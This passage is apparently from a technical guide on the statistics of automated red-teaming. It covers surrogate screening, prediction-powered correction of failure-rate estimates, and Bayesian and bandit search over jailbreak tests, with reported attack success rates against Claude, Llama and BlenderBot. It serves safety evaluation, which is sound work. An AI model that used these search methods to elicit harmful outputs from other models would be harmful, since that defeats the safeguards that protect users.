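Prompts that score worst on a surrogate usually score less badly on the target. A prompt's surrogate score depends partly on features that would also affect the target, and partly on the surrogate's own quirks and on luck. All of these tend to have worsened the scores of the worst-scoring prompts, but only the effect of the shared features carries over to the target. The resulting overestimate is the *selection error*.

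Suppose a team scores each prompt by how unsafe the reply is, and expresses the scores on each model in standard deviations from that model's average. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r and follow a joint normal distribution, then a prompt that scores z on the surrogate has

expected score on the target = r × z

with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The highest of 1,000 surrogate scores averages about 3.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the same prompt should score about 1.6 on the target. Its actual score could be well above or below that, since the standard deviation is 0.87, but the chance that it reaches 3.2 is only about 3%.

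| Number of candidates | Top score on the surrogate | Expected score on the target | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The top prompt from a longer list is better, but the surrogate also overestimates its score by more. The ranking can still be very useful. If the target's failures are the worst 5% of its scores, failures start at a score of about 1.64, and the top prompt of 1,000 has nearly a 50% chance of producing one, compared with 5% for a random prompt.

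Averaging the surrogate's scores over several replies per prompt, as Angell and colleagues did, removes much of the random variation and uses no queries to the target, but it can't remove the differences between the two models. The error may also be larger than the formula predicts when a program keeps rewriting prompts to raise their surrogate scores, because the program can find prompts on which the surrogate behaves unlike the target. This extra error won't show up in a correlation measured on ordinary candidates.

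To estimate r, the correlation between surrogate and target scores, a team needs target scores for a random sample of candidate prompts. With 50 prompts and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. The expected target score for the prompt the surrogate ranks highest out of 1,000 could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

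Selection error can also occur on the target. If a team sends 200 prompts once each and picks the ten worst replies, some of those replies will have been bad by chance. To estimate how often one of those ten prompts produces a bad reply, the team should send it several more times and calculate the failure rate from the new replies only.

### Correcting the surrogate's failure rate

The failure rate measured on a surrogate may differ from the target's, however many prompts are run. If 8% of 10,000 prompts cause the surrogate to fail, the margin of error for its failure rate is only about half a percentage point, but the target's rate could still be 3% or 20%. Running more prompts would narrow the margin of error but not the gap between the two models' rates.

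Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to correct such an estimate with a few trusted labels. They contrast it with two simpler methods. The first treats the predictions as real observations, which uses all the data but keeps their bias. The second uses only the trusted labels, which is valid but less precise.

For a red team, let f be 1 for a prompt on which the surrogate fails and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the target. The team has surrogate results for a large pool of N prompts and target results for a separate random sample of n prompts. The estimate is

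(average of f over the N prompts) − (average of f − y over the n prompts)

The second term estimates how far the surrogate's rate is from the target's. This is the calculation that lowered an estimate from 8% to 6% in the first section's worked example. The estimate has no systematic error, however poor the surrogate is, because any average bias in f appears in both terms and cancels out. The quality of the surrogate affects only the precision:

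standard error = √( variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N )

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. When N is very large, the second fraction is close to zero and the precision depends on how consistently the surrogate predicts the target.

Suppose the target fails on 10% of a very large pool of prompts and the team has 200 fresh labels from it. Without a surrogate, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the target on 92% of prompts, and its errors are split evenly between false alarms and missed failures. The difference f − y between the surrogate's label and the target's is then 1 on 4% of prompts, −1 on another 4% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.08. Using the surrogate gives a standard error of √(0.08/200), or 2.0 points, which is only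 slightly lower. With 98% agreement, the standard error falls to 1.0 point.

At 90% agreement, the standard error would be 2.2 points, worse than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this problem by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the predictions count. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the formula, it becomes

λ × (average of f over the N prompts) + (average of y − λf over the n prompts)

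Setting λ to 0 gives the estimate from labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the original correction. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and with a suitable λ the variance is no higher than with labels alone. When the pool is very large, the best λ multiplies the labels-only standard error by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between f and y. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, ρ equals Cohen's kappa.

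The table continues the worked example. The last column gives the number of target labels that would be as precise without a surrogate.

| Agreement with the target | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 2.1 points | 2.1 points | 200 |
| 85% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 206 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 249 |
| 92% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 289 |
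| 98% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 953 |

The best λ is the target's failure rate on prompts that the surrogate fails, minus its failure rate on the others. At 92% agreement, the target fails on 60% of the prompts that the surrogate fails (the transfer rate) and on 4.4% of the rest, so λ is about 0.56. If the target failed equally often on both groups, λ would be 0 and the formula would give the surrogate's results no weight.

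Team Astro's refusal predictor is an example of a weaker surrogate. The following figures assume that its error rates on the balanced test set also hold for the original mix, in which defenders refused 26% of messages. With 200 labels, the standard error of the estimated refusal rate would be 3.1 points without the surrogate, 3.8 with λ = 1 and 2.9 with the best λ. With the best λ, the surrogate would reduce the error as much as about 26 extra labels would, but it took roughly 31,000 examples to build.

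With few labels, the confidence interval is itself uncertain. At 98% agreement, a sample of 200 contains about four disagreements on average, and there is a 2% chance that it contains none. In that case, the formula would give an interval with almost no width. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't depend on large-sample approximations. These intervals are safer when labels are few, but usually wider.

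### Which target replies can serve as labels

The surrogate must not be trained on the labels used to correct it, because Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the prediction rule is independent of those labels. If a surrogate has memorised the 200 replies that the team later uses as labels, it will match all of them, and its measured error will be zero. The team will then report the surrogate's own failure rate with a very narrow interval around it.

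Training a surrogate and correcting its estimate on separate queries leaves fewer queries for the correction. Suppose a team can send 400 random queries to a target that fails 10% of the time. Using all 400 as labels gives a standard error of 1.5 points. If the team instead trains a surrogate on 200 and uses the other 200 as labels, the surrogate must agree with the target about 95% of the time to match that standard error, even with the best λ. A ready-made stand-in needs no training queries, so the team can use all 400 as labels.

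*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same replies to train surrogates and to correct for their errors. The method trains several surrogates by cross-validation and measures each one's errors only on the replies it didn't see. In simulations, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than training on half the labels and correcting with the other half. If surrogates trained this way agreed with the target 92% of the time, 400 queries would give a standard error of roughly 1.4 points with λ = 1, slightly below the 1.5 from labels alone.

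The labelled prompts must also come from the same population as the large pool. A team can't treat the prompts its surrogate ranked highest as a random sample, because the target fails on these more often than on the rest. It can still combine screening with a valid estimate by sampling the flagged and unflagged prompts separately. In the earlier screening example, the target failed on 40 of the 135 flagged prompts. If the random sample of 100 from the 865 unflagged prompts contains one failure, the team can estimate 8.65 failures among all the unflagged prompts and 48.65 in total, or 4.9% of the 1,000.

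The standard error of this estimate would be about 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for 235 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool. The team would also find about 41 failures instead of about 12. These figures leave out the replies used to train the predictor. They describe only this pool of prompts, and a more capable tester might write prompts that make the same target fail more often.

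## Iterative probing of the target itself

A team that probes the target directly doesn't need to ask whether its failures transfer, because every failure it finds comes from the target. The method is a loop:

1. Propose a test.
2. Send it to the target.
3. Judge the reply and record a score.
4. Update the estimate of which tests are likely to produce failures.
5. Choose the next test, and repeat until the budget runs out.

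If x_t is the test at step t, T the target and J the judge, then the score and the next test are

r_t = J(x_t, T(x_t))

x_{t+1} = O(x₁, r₁, …, x_t, r_t)

where O is the *optimiser*, the rule for choosing tests. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) runs a loop of this kind with general-purpose prompt optimisers, which developers normally use to improve a model's results on ordinary tasks.

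Probing the target directly avoids imitation error but not judge error, and the judge's scores also determine what the team tests next. Suppose the target fails on 10% of one family of tests and 4% of another, and the judge catches 75% of failures in both. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies in the first family and 10% in the second, the measured failure rates will be 9.3% and 12.6%, and the loop will send more queries to the second family even though the target fails less often there.

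A score based on one reply is also noisy. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeated each test against a target with varying random seeds to estimate how often it succeeds. With five repeats per test, 200 queries would cover only 40 tests. Without repeats, a test that only sometimes produces a failure may get a safe reply on its one try and never be run again.

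### Bayesian red teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, objected that earlier methods sent test after test to the target without learning from the results. They used *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding high values of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Here the function is the failure score of the target's reply. The procedure has six steps:

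1. Collect a pool of candidate prompts. Theirs held between 63,000 and 1 million.
2. Turn each prompt into an embedding.
3. Send a random sample to the target. A classifier scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counts as a failure.
4. Fit a *Gaussian process* to these scores. This is a statistical model that predicts a score for every untested prompt and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
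5. Pick the next batch with an *acquisition rule*, a formula for how useful each query is likely to be.
6. Send the batch, add the scores to the data, refit the model and repeat.

The Gaussian process assumes that prompts with similar embeddings get similar scores. With only one past result y, and ignoring randomness in the replies, its prediction for a new prompt is

predicted score = m + k(y − m)

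where m is the average score expected before any testing and k is the correlation between the two prompts' scores, which is higher when the embeddings are closer. The variance of the prediction is 1 − k² times what it was before the test. For example, if m is −0.6 and the tested prompt scored 0.4, a close neighbour with k = 0.8 has a predicted score of 0.2 and 36% of its original variance. A distant prompt with k = 0.1 has a predicted score of −0.5 and 99% of its original variance.

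The acquisition rule was *expected improvement*:

EI(u) = average of max( f(u) − λg(u) − b, 0 )

Here f(u) is the uncertain score of prompt u, and b is the best value so far. The diversity term g(u) measures how much the wording of u overlaps with that of the failures already found, and λ sets the weight of this term. The program adjusted λ during the search. When calculating b, it treated every score above 0 as 0, because otherwise one extreme failure would raise b and the search would pass over ordinary failures.

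Expected improvement rises with the uncertainty of a prompt's predicted score as well as with the score itself. For example, if b is 0 and the diversity term is left out, a prompt with a predicted score of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008. A prompt with a lower predicted score of −0.3 but a standard deviation of 0.6 has an expected improvement of 0.119, so the program would test it first.

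The main target was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, and the budget was 20,000 queries. The table gives the share of queries that produced a failure. The last two methods also used a classifier's rating of how offensive each prompt was, and the last one could change a few words of a prompt before sending it.

| Source of the prompts | Random choice | Bayesian | Most offensive prompts first | Bayesian with prompt ratings | Bayesian with ratings and edits |
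|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 41.2% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 72.3% |
| ConvAI2 (small talk) | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 45.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 66.4% |

The basic Bayesian method improved most on random choice where failures were rarest. It found 13 times as many failures among Bloom's prompts but only twice as many in the adversarial dialogues. The fourth column shows a stronger baseline, which sends the most offensive prompts first and learns nothing from the target's replies. In three of the five pools, it came within a percentage point of the Bayesian method that used the same ratings. Editing prompts produced the largest gains, so being able to write new tests mattered more than how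 existing ones were chosen.

Some of these failures also depended on the prompts being offensive. The classifier scored each reply together with its prompt, so an offensive prompt could have raised the score of a mild reply. When the researchers removed offensive prompts from Bloom's pool, the best method's hit rate fell from 41.2% to 15.6%. They acknowledged that their classifier could produce false positives and suggested a higher threshold or human scoring.

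Even the smallest budget in these experiments was 5,000 queries, 25 times a budget of 200. With that many queries to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, the basic method raised the hit rate from 10.7% to 40.4%.

*Chatter Attack* (2026) still uses the same recipe, combining a Gaussian process with expected improvement to search for inputs that make a model waste computing resources. Another black-box search, *REPRO* (2026), reports success on every harmful behaviour in three public benchmarks across 36 target models. Its success rate is the share of behaviours for which the search succeeded, so it can't be compared with the hit rates in the table, which are the share of queries that produced a failure.

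Bayesian red teaming has its own small surrogate, a Gaussian process that predicts the score of a reply without predicting the reply, much as a decision predictor does. Whereas a screening team trains its predictor once before using it, the Gaussian process starts from a small random sample and learns from every later batch, so the same queries both train it and find failures.

### Dividing a budget among families of tests

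A simpler approach is to group the tests into families and estimate only a failure rate for each. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The team has to balance exploitation (using the family with the highest failure rate so far) against exploration (trying families it knows little about).

A standard rule, UCB1, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each family's observed failure rate:

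score of family i = k_i / n_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

where k_i is the number of failures in n_i tries and n is the total number of tries. The next test comes from the family with the highest score. In a worked example, family A has produced 4 failures in 40 tries and family B has produced 1 in 10. Both rates are 10%, and n is 50. The scores are 0.10 + 0.44 = 0.54 for A and 0.10 + 0.88 = 0.98 for B, so the team tries B next. If both families continue to produce failures 10% of the time, the rule will favour B until it has had about as many tries as A.

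Two other rules are common. *Epsilon-greedy* usually picks the family with the best record and otherwise picks one at random. *Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each family's failure rate, draws one value from each distribution and picks the family with the highest draw. Family B's distribution is wider than A's because B has been tried less, so B will often have the higher draw.

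*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) tested all three rules in simulations of the Nova challenge with seven families of tests. Each simulation began with 200 probing conversations that cycled through the families, followed by 200 in which the planner chose the family. The paper's version of UCB used a larger exploration bonus than UCB1. The table gives the success rate in the second 200 conversations.

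| Target | Each family in turn | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Adaptation helped far more against Claude than against the other two models. With Llama, six of the seven families succeeded at least 79% of the time when the planner used each in turn, so choosing among them could gain little. Against Claude, the best families must have done much better than the 29% average. The five-point gap between UCB and Thompson sampling on Claude could easily be due to chance, since each figure comes from 200 conversations.

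The table leaves out the conversations used for probing. The Nova tournaments didn't score them, but an independent team must count them against its query budget. If the probing stage against Claude also succeeded 29% of the time, Thompson sampling would produce 58 + 141 = 199 successes in 400 conversations, and using each family in turn would produce 116. The success rate over the whole budget would then rise from 29% to 50%, compared with 70.5% when the probing stage is left out.

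Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the tournaments because it kept testing a wider range of families. Against Llama, epsilon-greedy used one family in 147 of its 200 conversations, and Thompson sampling never used two of the families. UCB used no family in more than 57 conversations.

UCB was less useful when the team added a second planner to choose among ten categories of harmful subject, because it spread its tests almost evenly across them. It did so because the UCB1 bonus was larger than most differences between failure rates. With 200 tries spread evenly over ten categories, the bonus is √(2 ln 200 / 20), or 0.73. The team used epsilon-greedy for this choice instead. The overall success rate was 87.5% with epsilon-greedy and 85% with UCB, a difference that could be due to chance.

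The planner relied on automatic judges, and the team chose them to avoid false alarms. One candidate judge for malicious code caught 98.8% of the malicious examples, but only 62.5% of the examples it flagged were malicious. The team preferred a judge that caught 75.0% and whose flags were correct 88.2% of the time, because false alarms would have directed the planner to the wrong tests.

Even so, the planner made some poor choices in the second tournament. Against one defender, it ran 111 conversations with a family that succeeded 25.2% of the time and only 69 with one that succeeded 43.5% of the time. These rates come from the official annotation, which the planner didn't have during the round.

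### Searching a map of topics

Bandit planners learn about each family separately. Team PurCL, the eventual winner among the attackers, arranged its tests so that each result also changed the estimates for similar tests. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which is unrelated to Team Astro's.

PurCL's map has several dimensions, which for vulnerable code include the type of bug, the type of task and the setting in which the code will run. Each dimension is a tree with broad classes at the top and specific entries at the bottom. For example, the team grouped the nearly 1,000 entries in a catalogue of software weaknesses under four broad classes of bug. A test combines one specific entry from each tree.

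The program chooses an entry by Thompson sampling at every level of the tree. Starting at the top, it draws a plausible failure rate for each branch, based on the successes and failures recorded below it, and follows the branch with the highest draw. It repeats this until it reaches an entry.

The tree makes better use of a small budget because results are pooled at the higher levels. Suppose a class contains ten types of bug and the team tries each type twice. The team learns almost nothing about any one type from two tries, but 4 failures in all 20 tries give a useful first estimate for the class. The method depends on grouping the bug types well, because if a model handles one type badly and the other nine well, the class average will hide the problem.

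Before sending anything to the target, the team filled in its map by writing 3,000 prompts spread evenly over it and running them through a panel of other models and code-analysis tools. It then began the loop on the target with cases on which the panel had disagreed, and replaced the panel's estimates with the target's results as they came in. PurCL's method therefore combined surrogates, in the form of the panel, with direct probing of the target.

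In a simulation based on tournament data, the map outperformed a bandit planner when the budget was 100 to 300 conversations. With larger budgets, both methods settled on the most vulnerable types of prompt and performed about equally well. The simulation covered 30 types of prompt and averaged results over 1,000 trials, but it used average success rates for each type, so it didn't test how well the method works on a target that changes.

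The tournaments provide weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues compared their bandit planner from the second tournament with the new system in the third. Against one defender, their success rate on security questions rose from 22% to over 90%. Against the same defender, their success rate on code fell by about 20%, which they attributed mainly to errors by their automatic judge. The defenders and other parts of the attacking system had also changed between tournaments, so it is unknown how much the map contributed to either result.

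### When the target is more capable than the tester

A language model can also run the loop by reading earlier replies and scores and writing the next test. Some automated evaluation pipelines work this way. A model takes a short description of a behaviour, writes a set of scenarios, plays the user in each one and scores the transcripts. In an adaptive version, it makes several attempts at each scenario and uses the scores of earlier attempts to plan later ones. Some pipelines also influence how the target picks its next word, but this requires the target's token probabilities, which most black-box testers don't have.

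The success of such a loop depends on how capable the tester model is compared with the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this on more than 600 pairs of tester and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first removed the tester models' refusals so that these wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill. Each tester then applied up to four published methods to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers counted a request as successful if any attempt worked, and kept the best method for each pair.

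They defined capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the tester's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the *capability gap* is

δ = ln( a / (1 − a) ) − ln( t / (1 − t) )

It is positive if the tester has the higher score. For most targets, the success rate s followed an S-shaped curve:

ln( s / (1 − s) ) = kδ + b

The median curve had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It predicts a success rate of about 31% when tester and target both score 60%. The prediction falls to 8% if the target scores 80% instead, and rises to 71% if the tester scores 80% and the target 60%. Because each request allowed up to 25 attempts, the share of individual queries that succeed would usually be lower than these rates.

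Four early Llama models were much harder to make fail than their scores predicted, which shows that safety training can outweigh a difference in capability. The researchers left the worst-fitting ones out of the median. The most capable target in the study was OpenAI's o3, so applying the curve to today's models means extrapolating well beyond the data. The direction of the effect still matters to outside teams, which often have to test a leading commercial model with a weaker open one. They may find few failures because their tester is weak, even if the target has many.

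The quality of the judge inside the loop mattered less. With two fixed tester models, replacing the judge hardly changed whether at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded. A better judge only helped identify the successful one. A team that saves every reply can therefore rejudge them later with a better model, without using more queries. This doesn't extend to bandit planners, where the judge's scores determine which families get the remaining budget.

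### The limits of probing

Each step of the loop requires a query and a judgement, and the steps have to happen in order. A team can save time by sending tests in batches, as Lee and colleagues did, but then it has to choose each test in a batch without the results of the others. In a multi-turn test, the team may need five replies before it learns the outcome.

An adaptive search can also settle too early on the first weakness it finds. A planner that drops a family if its first five replies are all safe would lose about 33% of families with a true failure rate of 20%. Exploration bonuses and random tests reduce this risk, but they use queries that could have gone to families that have already produced failures.

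The loop may also return many versions of one failure. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* reports that a tester model trained only to succeed tends to produce nearly identical successful attacks. The paper's method first generates a wide range of goals, then rewards the tester for succeeding in ways that differ from its past attempts.

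Measures of variety can miss this problem. The Nova organisers multiplied each attacker's success rate by a diversity score based on the wording of its successful conversations. In one match-up, this lowered the rate only from 59.5% to 57.5%. Sahai and colleagues note that the measure encouraged attackers to paraphrase tests that had already worked. An attacker could therefore get a high score by triggering the same failure with many different wordings. The diversity term in Bayesian red teaming also compares wording, so it has the same weakness.

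Probing results become outdated when the target changes. RedTWIZ's final success rate fell from 34.93% in the second tournament to 12.29% in the third, although the team had added its second planner in between. Horal and colleagues attribute part of the decline to stronger defenders. A surrogate also becomes outdated when the target changes, but a bandit planner can recover quickly if it gives less weight to old results, since it has only a few numbers to relearn.

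When the budget runs out, the team has a list of failures and a record of which tests were promising, but no model it can keep querying. It can't try out new conversations or generate the thousands of outcomes needed to train a scoring model. It also can't get the target's failure rate directly from the results, because the tests weren't a random sample.

### Comparing the budgets

Suppose a team has 400 queries. It uses 200 on random tests, which produce failures 5% of the time, and trains a surrogate on the replies. It uses the other 200 on tests chosen using the surrogate, which produce failures 15% of the time. The team finds 10 + 30 = 40 failures. Adaptive probing that produces failures 10% of the time on average over all 400 queries also finds 40.

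More generally, let B be the budget, n the number of queries used for training data, h₀ the hit rate while collecting that data, h_s the hit rate on the surrogate's recommendations, and h_p the average hit rate of probing over the whole budget. Building a surrogate finds more failures if

n·h₀ + (B − n)·h_s > B·h_p

which is the same as

h_s > h_p + n(h_p − h₀) / (B − n)

The last term accounts for collecting the training data. It shrinks as the budget grows because the team collects that data only once. The next table uses the example's figures and changes only the budget.

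| Total budget | Hit rate the surrogate needs in order to match probing |
|---|---|
| 300 | 20.0% |
| 400 | 15.0% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.1% |

The table somewhat favors surrogates, because probing also improves with a larger budget as the loop learns where the failures are. In the RedTWIZ simulation against Claude, for example, a surrogate trained on the first 200 conversations would have needed a hit rate of 70.5% on the other 200 just to match Thompson sampling.

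Small differences in these totals could easily be due to chance. With 400 queries and a hit rate of 10%, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about six, so a team that ran each method once and found 40 failures with one and 48 with the other couldn't tell which was better. The totals also count repeated versions of one failure separately, so a team that cares more about finding new kinds of failure should compare the number of distinct causes instead.

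A hybrid approach can avoid spending extra queries on training data by probing adaptively from the start and training a surrogate on the replies. Suppose probing has a hit rate of 8% in the first 200 queries and would reach 12% in the second 200, for a total of 40 failures. If a surrogate trained on the first 200 replies can be used to select tests with a hit rate of 15%, the total rises to 16 + 30 = 46. The hybrid finds more failures whenever the tests selected with the surrogate have a higher hit rate than continued probing would. But the replies come mostly from areas where probing has already found failures, so the surrogate may predict failures poorly elsewhere.

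The other kind of hybrid starts with a stand-in, as PurCL did, and uses the target's replies to correct it. The team has to decide how much to trust the stand-in at first. Suppose the stand-in fails on 30% of a family's tests, and the team counts this as 3 failures in 10 tries on the target. If the target then handles 20 tests from that family safely, the estimated failure rate falls to 3 in 30, or 10%. If the team had counted the stand-in's result as 30 failures in 100 tries, the same 20 safe replies would lower the estimate only to 25%, and the planner would keep wasting queries on the family.

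Starting with a surrogate works only if some of the tests it suggests also make the target fail. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses α for the probability that a single suggestion does so. If α is 2%, 200 independent suggestions are almost certain to include a success, but if α is 0.1%, they probably won't. A team can't know α in advance, but if none of the first 50 suggestions makes the target fail, α is probably below about 6%. If probing the target directly is already finding failures more often than that, the team should use the rest of its budget on probing.
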